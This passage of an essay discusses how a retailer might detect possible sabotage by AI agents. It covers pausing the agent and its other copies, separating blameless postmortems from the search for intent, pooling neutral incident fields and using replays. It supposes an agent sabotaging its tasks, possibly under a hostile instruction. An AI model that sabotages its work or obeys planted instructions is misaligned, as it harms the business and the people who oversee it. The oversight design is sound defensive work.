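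Pausing the agent leaves its edits in place, so engineers also need to review its lasting changes, starting with those that could do the most damage. They should consider pausing other copies of the same model, because a tendency the copies share would continue in the others after one is paused. K then includes everything those copies were doing. If one of them was adding database servers during busy periods, pausing it could bring down the shop.

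### Suspicion and blameless reviews

The threshold for a pause is far too low to justify an accusation. At 3%, thirty-two out of thirty-three pauses would be unnecessary. If a retailer reported each one as suspected sabotage, people would soon stop taking the reports seriously.

A search for intent can also undermine blameless postmortems, because suspicion quickly spreads to the people around the agent. If a hostile instruction might explain the incident, the engineer who edited the retry guide and whoever wrote the agent's prompt become suspects. Engineers may then keep quiet about slightly odd incidents, which are the ones pooling depends on. Companies can react in the same way. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the August report because Anthropic had revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Anthropic would have less reason to do so again if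 every admission counted against it.

Assuming good faith can also mislead reviewers. They may miss a pattern across fifty incidents even if each review is right, on its own evidence, to conclude that "the agent made an understandable mistake".

The retailer can keep the postmortem separate from the search for sabotage. The postmortem would still describe what the agent did and what effect it had. For every incident, suspicious or not, the reviewers would also fill in a few neutral fields: the model version, the direction of the error, who lost and who gained, and which guides the agent had read. Because they fill in the same fields every time, doing so wouldn't imply that they suspect anyone. A small separate team would pool these entries and run the replays.

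That team needs a rule for when to raise a concern. It could choose not to report single flags, ask the supplier for help if the errors still lean one way after correction for shared causes, and use the word "sabotage" only if replays show that the agent's choice depends on the harm. Suppliers will sometimes object that their model just made mistakes. They will usually be right, and they can use the fields to show it, for example by pointing to a guide that all the failing copies had read.
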